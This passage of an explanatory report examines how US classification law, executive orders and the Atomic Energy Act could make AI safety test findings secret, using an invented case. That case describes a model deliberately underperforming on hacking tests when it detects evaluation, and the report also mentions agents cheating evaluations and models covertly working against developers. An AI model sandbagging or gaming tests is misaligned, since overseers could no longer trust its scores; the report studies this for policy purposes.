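# Classification and secrecy rules applied to AI safety research findings

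## How governments arrange access to AI models and what researchers find

AI safety research includes testing AI models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and behaviour that their developers did not intend. Since 2023 the governments of the United States and the United Kingdom have done some of this testing themselves, often on unreleased models. The findings can become secret if an official classifies them, a statute restricts them because of their subject, a contract forbids the tester to publish them, or an agency simply does not release them. Most of the American rules that allow this secrecy are decades older than today's models and were written with weapons, patents and military technology in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to a finding about a language model.

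*Government-brokered access* means access to an AI model, often before release, that a government body arranges with the developer for its own staff or for outside researchers. A *finding* is anything people learn from such access, whether a measurement, a weakness, a behaviour or a way of testing. *Alignment research* studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to make them do so.

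### Who arranges the access

In the United States, a small office in the Commerce Department arranges government access to AI models. It has had three names in three years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a directive from President Biden in November 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). President Trump repealed Biden's order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The repeal also ended a framework that had required companies to share safety data on advanced models with the government, so the office now depends on companies agreeing to take part.

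In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tasked the new centre with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the main role had stayed largely the same. In his statement, Lutnick complained of censorship "under the guise of national security". A year later, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

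The office got its third name in autumn 2026. An executive order in late September directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official list of duties repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It was still called CAISI when it did most of the work described below.

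AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report of November 2026, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The head of NIST was filling in as its leader, after one director lost the post within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. Two anonymous former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If the officials are right, someone other than the testers may decide what the public hears about the tests.

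An office of this size has to borrow expertise, and it does so through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024. The first members came from the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy (including ten national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop tests and assess risks together, and carry out red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Their work covers subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

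NIST is a civilian standards body that normally publishes its work, but the National Security Agency and the nuclear laboratories handle secrets every day, and some of their staff have the authority to classify information. Once evaluators from those agencies join a test, the results are in the hands of people with different habits and rules about secrecy.

Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. NIST's list of the centre's updates includes joint US–UK tests of models before their release. A finding from a joint test can fall under both countries' secrecy laws.

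Outside researchers can gain access too. In December 2025 the American centre invited experts to register their interest, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a joint research agreement on privacy-preserving evaluations with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that its owner does not want to hand over. So a university scientist could plausibly test an unreleased model under an arrangement with the government, though how often this happens is unclear.

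Developers also grant researchers access themselves, under contracts to which the government is not a party. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Such access is likely to grow. After a meeting with the companies that signed the administration's voluntary AI accord, the White House said they had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Secrecy terms that an agency writes into its own agreements would not bind researchers working under these company contracts, but rules that apply to anyone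 in the country still would.

### What the developers supply

The clearest public account of government-brokered access is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, as well as other research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of these evaluations took place before release.

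Most of the forty-odd evaluations seem to have produced no public report, and this was already the case before anyone reported an instruction to stop. Among the updates that NIST lists up to June 2026, the evaluations of particular models are mostly of those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, plus the joint tests with the British institute.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Companies train a released model to refuse requests for help with, say, breaking into a computer, and they may add filters that block such requests. A model that refuses will score badly on a hacking test even if it has the skill, and anyone who gets past the refusals can use that skill. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the evaluators' interest in "unmitigated capabilities," meaning what the model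 can do without safeguards.

When a company gives only the government access to an unreleased model, other researchers cannot repeat the government's experiments. They can try if the company later releases the model, but the version without safeguards may never leave the company and the government. Ordinary secrecy often fails because someone else discovers the same thing. That is much less likely here, at least for a while, so a finding that the government withholds may stay secret.

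The agreements also support testing in classified environments, meaning rooms and computer systems that the government has approved for secret material. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST announced only that the agreements allow such testing, and did not say that every model would undergo it. The centre's own duties still refer to unclassified evaluations. NIST gave no reason for the provision, but a likely one is that some test questions are secret. It is hard to check whether a model knows how a nuclear weapon works without using material that describes one.

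NIST's announcement contained no terms on who may publish what. The White House later finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) in August 2026, but did not release it either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore have to infer from general law what testers may disclose.

### Four kinds of finding

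**Capability measurements** record how well a model does something. CAISI's cyber evaluations test whether models can find vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them and automate longer stretches of an attack. A public example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released about six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. NIST (2026) published a chart of aggregate scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model scoring 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

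**Weaknesses in safeguards** are ways of getting a model to do what its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) will read, and the agent follows them. CAISI called GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security mixed, though it appeared potentially more robust against both attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison. NIST added that people who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. The level of detail in these findings matters a lot, because reporting that a model is easy to jailbreak warns users, but publishing the text of a working jailbreak lets others use it.

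**Observations of behaviour** concern things a model does without being asked, such as deceiving its users or acting differently because it has detected a test. Alignment researchers care about these findings most, but official sources contain the least information about them. The American centre's duties mention covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The closest item on its current page is a research blog post about cheating in agent evaluations, where an agent earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. More direct work is being done under developers' own contracts. Apollo's task at OpenAI is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Government testers may well see such behaviour by accident while running a hacking test on an unreleased model,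 in which case the finding arises during a national security evaluation.

**Test methods** are how researchers obtain all the other findings. Some concern statistical analysis, and others concern what to examine. The NIST paper AI 800-3 argues that evaluations become more valid when evaluators explicitly state the statistical model behind their analysis. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the evaluation of agents, told AP that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. Publishing a method can reveal sensitive information, even though methods look like the safest kind of finding to publish, because a method can be inseparable from secret test questions and a good one may produce a number that somebody wants to keep secret.

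One document can contain several of these. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, includes both capability scores and safeguard results. A secrecy rule that applies to one page of a report can in practice delay the whole report.

### Four questions and an invented case

The secrecy rules differ so much in age and purpose that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What triggers it? Sometimes an official has to act. Under other rules the subject matter is enough, or a signature on an agreement, or a step such as filing a patent application or sharing technical data with a foreigner.
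2. Who decides? It may be an official with a special power, an agency, a research sponsor or, in one case, nobody at all.
3. Whom does it bind? A rule may cover government employees only, or people who have signed something, or everyone. For a university researcher this is usually the question that counts.
4. How does it end? Some restrictions carry a date. Others last until someone lifts them, and a finding about an AI model can lose most of its scientific value within a year.

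To see what the answers mean in practice, suppose that CAISI arranges for a researcher at an American university to spend two weeks with a model that its developer has not yet released. The case is invented, numbers included. The researcher gives the model 100 hacking exercises in the usual test format, and it solves 30. The researcher then removes the signs that give a test away, so that the exercises look like ordinary work, and the model solves 55. A gap like this could come from clearer wording, so the researcher also reads the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. In the first round it repeatedly refers to being in a test and to holding back. The two weeks have produced three results:

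- (a) the model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test;
- (b) a method reveals this, by comparing disguised with undisguised exercises and checking the written reasoning;
- (c) the model's cyber score is higher once the researcher uses the method: 55, where the ordinary test gave 30.

Part (a) is an observation of behaviour, (b) is a test method and (c) is a capability measurement. Alignment researchers would want (a) and (b) immediately, because other models may be doing the same and every score people now rely on could be too low. A security official would look first at (c). The parts are hard to separate, because the best evidence for (a) is the gap between two scores, and one of those scores is (c).

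Each of the next six sections, beginning with classification and Executive Order 14409, ends by identifying which of the three parts its rule would apply to. The case does not specify the researcher's nationality, who pays for the work, or what the researcher signed before the two weeks began, though under some of the rules the answer depends on those facts.

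## Classification by executive order

The ordinary system for keeping government secrets in the United States rests on a presidential order, not an act of Congress. President Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009 (White House, *Classified National Security Information*, 2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, reported that the National Security Council's staff began work on an overhaul in 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of the 2024 fiscal year (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). ISOO's director still described Executive Order 13526 as the source of the rules in August 2026 (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026), and no replacement appears to have followed.

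### What an official must establish

An official who classifies something for the first time makes an *original classification* decision. The order allows this only if four conditions hold together:

1. The official has written authority to classify.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
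4. The official concludes that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on the damage expected from unauthorized disclosure. Plain "damage" makes information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify should leave the information unclassified.

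Few people hold this authority. ISOO counted 1,661 delegations of it across 19 agencies in the 2024 fiscal year, 694 of them for Top Secret, and thought that many of the holders did not need it. At one agency, four officials with the authority had made no classification decisions in nearly 15 years. Someone at the Commerce Department can classify, because the department has at least one classification guide and only an authorised official can issue one. It is unclear whether anyone at the department's AI testing centre can. If not, the centre would have to ask a senior official in its own department, or a partner such as the National Security Agency (NSA), to classify a worrying result.

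Three of the eight categories easily fit AI findings. "Scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" could cover almost any measurement of a dangerous capability. Another category covers vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure when they relate to national security, which could include a model's abilities or a weakness it found in the software running a power grid. The wording doesn't limit this category to government systems. The category for weapons of mass destruction would cover a result showing that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent.

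Results from joint tests with the British institute can fall under a fourth subject, foreign government information, which includes anything the United States produces jointly with another government under an arrangement that requires confidentiality. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of this information causes damage, so an official classifying a confidential joint result has much less to prove.

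These subjects are so broad that an official can almost always find one that fits. Describing the damage is harder for some findings. An official could easily describe the harm from publishing a working jailbreak for a model that agencies use. The official would need a longer explanation for the observation that models sometimes notice when they are being tested, perhaps that a hostile government would learn not to trust American test scores.

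### When an outsider's finding counts as the government's

The condition about ownership, production and control matters most for a university researcher. The order does not define "produced for" or "control", but some cases are clear enough. Whatever government employees find at work is produced by the government. If the government pays a contractor to test a model and deliver a report, that report is produced for the government. If someone downloads an open-weight model and tests it at her own expense, the government cannot classify the result under the order, however alarming it is.

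Government-brokered access falls somewhere between these cases. If CAISI only introduces a researcher to a developer, the government seems to have a weak claim to control the results, because the company owns the model, the university pays the researcher, and nobody in government commissioned the work. The claim is stronger if the government also supplies money, computers or secret test questions, expects a report, or reserves a right to decide what the researcher may publish. The order's definition of "records" supports this reading, because it includes a contractor's or grantee's records only where the agreement puts them under the agency's control. Government control of the results may therefore depend on the terms the researcher signed before seeing the model.

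Contractors have some extra protection from classification. *§ 117.13 Classification*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), is the regulation for companies and universities that hold classified contracts, and it also covers information they originate outside those contracts. Such information is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information that the government gave the contractor earlier, and the government also at least partly owns the new information, had it produced or controls it. The executive order does not have the first requirement. Under the regulation, if a university with a classified contract in one laboratory studied a model in another, the result could not be classified unless it drew on classified information from the contract. Nuclear weapons information is an exception because a separate statute governs it.

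Section 1.3(e) of the 2009 executive order covers people who cannot classify information themselves but may be the first to see something dangerous. An employee, contractor, licensee or grantee who believes that new information needs classifying must protect it as though it were already classified and promptly send it to an agency with both an interest in the subject and the power to classify. The agency then has 30 days to decide, though the order sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

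This duty depends on what the researcher believes. Someone who honestly thinks a finding is harmless does not have to submit it, while a more cautious colleague with the same finding may be delayed by a month or more. The duty does not cover a researcher who has no contract, licence or grant from an agency.

### Derivative classification and compilation

Most classification involves no new judgement about damage. People who summarise or restate classified information in a new document carry over its marking, and they need no original classification authority to do so. This is *derivative classification*. They can also take the marking from a classification guide, in which an authorised official has listed which details of a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* gave 351,150 original decisions and 15,294,087 derivative ones, or about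 44 derivative for each original. The figures are old, but the system still works this way. Agencies were using more than two thousand guides when Obama signed his order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

A classification guide could matter more for AI testing than any single decision about a finding. If a guide classifies scores on a particular hacking benchmark as Secret, every later score on that benchmark is also Secret, whatever the model, without anyone having to judge whether disclosing it would do harm.

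The guides are often poor. In the 2024 fiscal year, ISOO examined nine from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found eight deficient in some way. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the user.

Officials can also classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal classification standards and that no single item shows. If government evaluators tested forty models against thirty kinds of industrial controller, the result for one model and one controller might be harmless, but the full table would show which equipment nearly every model could break into. An official could classify the table and leave the individual results unclassified, but only if the government owned, produced or controlled the table. The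 compilation rule would not let officials classify the same table if a student built it from published papers for her own thesis.

But the order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, wherever practicable, to put a small classified part in a separate addendum. One secret page therefore need not prevent the release of the rest of an evaluation report, provided the official agrees the page can be separated.

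### What officials may not classify

Section 1.7 of the 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". The 1982 order had almost the same sentence, so the rule has lasted through several presidencies. It is the closest thing in the 2009 order to a protection for open alignment research, but it is weak because the order does not define basic research, and the officials who want to classify a finding are the first to decide whether it is clearly related to national security.

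A study of why trained models behave differently under observation would count as basic research in most university departments. If a researcher sees the same behavior in an unreleased model during a government hacking evaluation, an official can easily point to a security connection. The bar on classifying basic research is therefore probably most useful for alignment work done outside security evaluations, but the government often has no claim to that information anyway.

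Officials also may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes, to spare anyone embarrassment, including their own agency, or to hold back competition. The rule on embarrassment could easily come up in AI testing. If a model deceived its evaluators, the agency's earlier scores may be wrong, which would embarrass both the agency and the developer. Officials may not classify the finding to avoid that embarrassment, but they may still classify it if its release would also do real damage. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell which reason motivated the decision.

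Anyone in government who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classifies information in violation of the order faces sanctions, which can include dismissal. The order gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court, but a person who requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act can sue for it, and a judge can then review whether the agency classified it properly. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security.

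An agency can reclassify information after officially releasing it only if the head of the agency personally approves in writing and the agency can recover the information without drawing undue attention. A report that thousands of people have downloaded could hardly meet that test. Unreleased findings are easier to classify. An agency can classify them even after receiving a public request for them, if a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. A leak does not end classification, and the contractor rule in the eCFR requires contractors to keep protecting classified information after it has appeared in the press.

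### Prepublication review

To see classified information, a person needs an official decision that they are eligible (in practice, a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The agreement can require *prepublication review*, which means submitting a text to an official before publishing it.

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1980. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He then published a book about the fall of Saigon without seeking it. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Court still held, six to three, that Snepp had broken his duty, and it gave the government his profits from the book.

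An alignment researcher who accepts a clearance to use a secret test set could, like Snepp, have to submit manuscripts for review long after the project ends, even those that contain no secrets. How much the researcher must submit would depend on the wording of the agreement. A court might treat a visiting academic more leniently than Snepp, who was an intelligence officer in a position of special trust.

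Executive Order 13526 makes it harder to contest the reviewer's decision. The order excludes documents that an author must submit for prepublication review from both its challenge procedure and mandatory declassification review. Staffing may also be a problem. According to ISOO, agencies had the equivalent of 58 full-time declassification staff on prepublication review in fiscal year 2024, compared with 539 on Freedom of Information requests.

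The order's own sanctions apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They do not apply to researchers with no such tie to the government, although the Espionage Act and other criminal statutes can apply to people who have signed no agreement with the government.

### How classification ends

The official who classifies information must set a date or an event on which the classification ends. If the official cannot determine an earlier date or event, the period is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Officials can keep key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and the identities of human intelligence sources secret for longer. Records of permanent historical value normally become public after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them, including records that reveal current vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure.

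Ten years is too long to classify most AI findings, since a developer may withdraw the model they concern after two. The order gives officials a better option, which is to end classification at an event, such as the model's public release or the developer's fix for a weakness. However, the order does not require them to choose an event, and the ten-year date is the easy default.

Under the order, people who lawfully hold classified information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its status when they think it improper. Under the rule for contractors in the eCFR, a contractor first raises the matter with the agency that awarded the contract, then makes a formal written challenge. After 60 days without a written answer, it asks the agency that oversees its security for help. After 120 days without a response, it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. It must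 protect the information throughout.

Everyone else has to use *mandatory declassification review*. Any member of the public can ask an agency to review a classified document, and the agency must release whatever no longer meets the standards for classification, unless another law justifies withholding it. The request has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult if nobody outside knows that the test took place. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is classified. It can also decline to review anything it has already reviewed in the past two years.

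A requester who loses can appeal to the same panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. Its decisions bind the whole government unless the President overrules them. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 pending appeals, according to ISOO, more than half of them filed because an agency had missed its deadline to answer. Under new procedures, the panel will look for rulings that settle several appeals at once and will vote on sending unanswered cases back to the agencies. Sending cases back will shorten the panel's list, but those requesters will again be waiting for agencies that have already missed a deadline.

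There is no comparable official figure for how much information agencies classify unnecessarily. ISOO reviewed 161 classified documents in the 2024 fiscal year and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, but the most common fault was a missing list of sources, so the figure measures poor paperwork more than excessive secrecy. However, the director's letter to the President referred to "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". President Trump also gave agency heads 45 days to report on whether their policies lead to more classification than necessary, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*.

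### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after a pressure campaign by prominent technology figures.

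Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The Commerce Department, through NIST, only consults. This puts security agencies in charge of a kind of testing that CAISI, part of a civilian standards body, was already doing.

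The benchmark is to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold at which one becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and others. This could mean setting the general threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. Since developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, the Director presumably does both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" any further. If the threshold stays inside the classified process, outsiders could learn that a model is covered without learning how capable it had to be.

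Strictly read, "classified" describes the benchmarking process, not every result. Executive Order 14409 does not change the conditions in Executive Order 13526, so to be classified, each result still needs an official's decision or a marking based on a classification guide or source document. Most detailed results will probably be classified, because scores on secret tasks can reveal something about the tasks, and a guide would establish in advance which results are classified.

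Agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not specify who judges this, when to share or how much detail to give, and it creates no enforceable rights. If an assessment is classified, researchers must also have a need to know, which the White House order of 2009 defines as needing the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A cleared researcher working for an agency can meet that requirement, but an independent one who wants to check the result for a paper probably can't. Sharing would be useful to most alignment researchers only if officials wrote an unclassified version.

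The voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which may itself happen before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The 30-day limit doesn't affect how long a finding stays secret. An official could classify a result on the last day of access and mark it to stay classified for ten years. The access also comes with nondisclosure requirements, which are separate from classification. The government has not published the finished framework.

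Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing new AI models. Lennett noted that the May draft contained the same statement, after some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". This reassures developers but does little for researchers, because it covers models and not findings about them. A company could release a model to everyone while the government's best measurement of the model's hacking ability stayed secret.

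Even for models, the denial limits only what section 3 authorises. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It also warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out. Such gaps, however, also leave the government with fewer findings to classify, because it gets no early access from those developers.

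### The rules applied to the invented case

In the case of the researcher with the two-week visit, the first question is whose information the results are. If CAISI only made the introduction, the university paid, and the exercises contained no government secrets, officials probably cannot classify any part of the work, including the score of 55. If the researcher worked under a contract and owed the centre a report, all three parts were produced for the government, and whether officials can classify each one depends on its content.

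Part (c), the higher cyber score, is the most likely to be classified. It is a capability of a system, and an official can easily describe the damage from releasing it, because a hostile state could learn from the score that the model is worth stealing. Part (b), the method, looks much more like basic research. Comparing disguised exercises with undisguised ones harms nobody by itself. But if the exercises came from the NSA's classified benchmark, any paper that reproduced them would be classified at the same level.

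An official could classify part (a) or leave it public. The researcher has a decent argument against classification, because the order bars classifying basic research and it is a scientific observation that a model can hold back when it detects a test. But this model held back in a government evaluation, so its official score was too low, and an official might call that a vulnerability in the government's testing. The sensible compromise would be to publish (a) and (b) and move the two scores, 30 and 55, to a classified addendum. Other researchers would then know that the model had held back and how to look for it, but they could not judge the size of the effect until they could test the model themselves.

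## Nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons or nuclear material that fits the definition of *Restricted Data* is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone from library books. People call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Unlike classification under Executive Order 13526, this secrecy requires neither an official's decision nor a government claim to the information. Even a researcher who has no government contract and has signed nothing must obey the Act.

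### How the law came about

In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist traces nuclear secrecy back to scientists. From February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission, and in June 1940 scientists set up a committee to review such papers before publication. The committee sent sensitive papers to a few researchers and planned to publish them later under their original dates, so that the authors would keep the credit. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction continues. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which was always in short supply. Withholding the graphite paper may have slowed the German weapons programme, though much of any delay was due to the Germans' own error.

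Congress put nuclear secrecy into law in 1946. The first draft of the bill would have left basic nuclear science free and controlled only the related technical information, but Congress could not find a workable line between the two, and the final Act controlled nearly everything. By 1954 American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology abroad, so Congress passed a new Act that made release easier. Under the 1946 Act the Atomic Energy Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect defence and security. Since 1954 the U.S. Code has required officials to declassify any data they find can be published "without undue risk", which lets them accept some risk for the sake of openness. The 1954 Act also added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data and kept the born-secret rule.

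### What the Act makes secret

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act say that Restricted Data means all data about any of these subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the making of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

Restricted Data excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. "Design" covers blueprints and the research and development data behind them, and research and development includes "theoretical analysis". A calculation on paper can therefore be Restricted Data even if nobody has built anything.

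The Commission no longer exists, and the Department of Energy now has its powers over secrecy. The department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, are narrower than the Act. New information stays secret only if it fits the definition and its release is reasonably expected to cause undue risk. The director of the department's Office of Classification decides this after considering, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help terrorists and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the director cannot classify the information. The rules presume that basic science, including mathematics and theoretical physics, is unclassified and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data.

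*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the director decides whether it is. Restricted Data has no expiry date, and a leak does not declassify it. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose declassifying information.

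The department's rules add a step for private work that the Act does not mention. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that someone generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Quist doubts that rules of this kind fit the Act. On his reading, the Act's definition alone makes information Restricted Data, and officials can only declassify it. A private researcher who works out part of a weapon design would be wise to treat it as secret, because the Act makes it secret at once, even though the department's rules call for a decision that nobody has yet made.

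In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set out expiry dates for many of its regulations, to take effect on 13 July unless significant objections arrived. PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years* lists the nuclear classification rules among those that would lapse after five years unless extended. If they lapsed, the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule would remain in force without the tests that now limit it.

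### Crimes and injunctions

Restricted Data is secret whatever its holder intends, but most people commit a crime by sharing it only if they have a particular state of mind. The main offences are in the U.S. Code section *Communication of Restricted Data* and the sections that follow it.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
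| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that the data will serve either purpose | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Current and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, and the contractors' and licensees' staff | Knowing disclosure, with reason to believe that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

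The last of these U.S. Code offences matters most to someone testing a model under a federal contract. A contractor can commit it without intending harm, for example by emailing a transcript containing nuclear information to an uncleared co-author. Creating Restricted Data is not an offence for anyone, according to Quist, although its creator may lack the clearance to keep it.

The government can also act before publication. The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* (2016) allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop anyone who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation, so a magazine can face a court order even if no one has committed a crime.

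### Private inventions and a student's bomb

Officials have mostly obtained secrecy by asking for it. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies researching gas centrifuges for enriching uranium stopped at the Commission's request. In 1972 the Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation, the process used to enrich uranium, to report every method that worked so that the Commission could advise on classification, according to Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists.

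Formal decisions to classify private work are rare. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that some privately generated information about SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, was Restricted Data. Quist calls this the first such decision under rules the department issued in 1998. The director of the Office of Classification recalled at least one other case, involving technology similar to AVLIS (atomic vapor laser isotope separation), and Secrecy News corrected its earlier statement that SILEX was the only case ever. A former director remembered that the government had also considered some laser fusion technology classified in the early 1970s, when the private company KMS Fusion was developing it. These are recollections, but they suggest that the government has used the rule on private inventors more often than its published decisions show.

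In a more famous case, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Their post cites no order or decision, and Quist's list of disputes over privately generated Restricted Data does not include Phillips, so the claim remains unconfirmed. If the design was sound, the Act may have made it secret without anyone classifying it, which could explain how the story arose.

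### *United States v. The Progressive*

The government has gone to court over privately held Restricted Data at least once. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland wrote an article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", for the political magazine *The Progressive*. It was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He thought citizens needed such information to form opinions about nuclear weapons.

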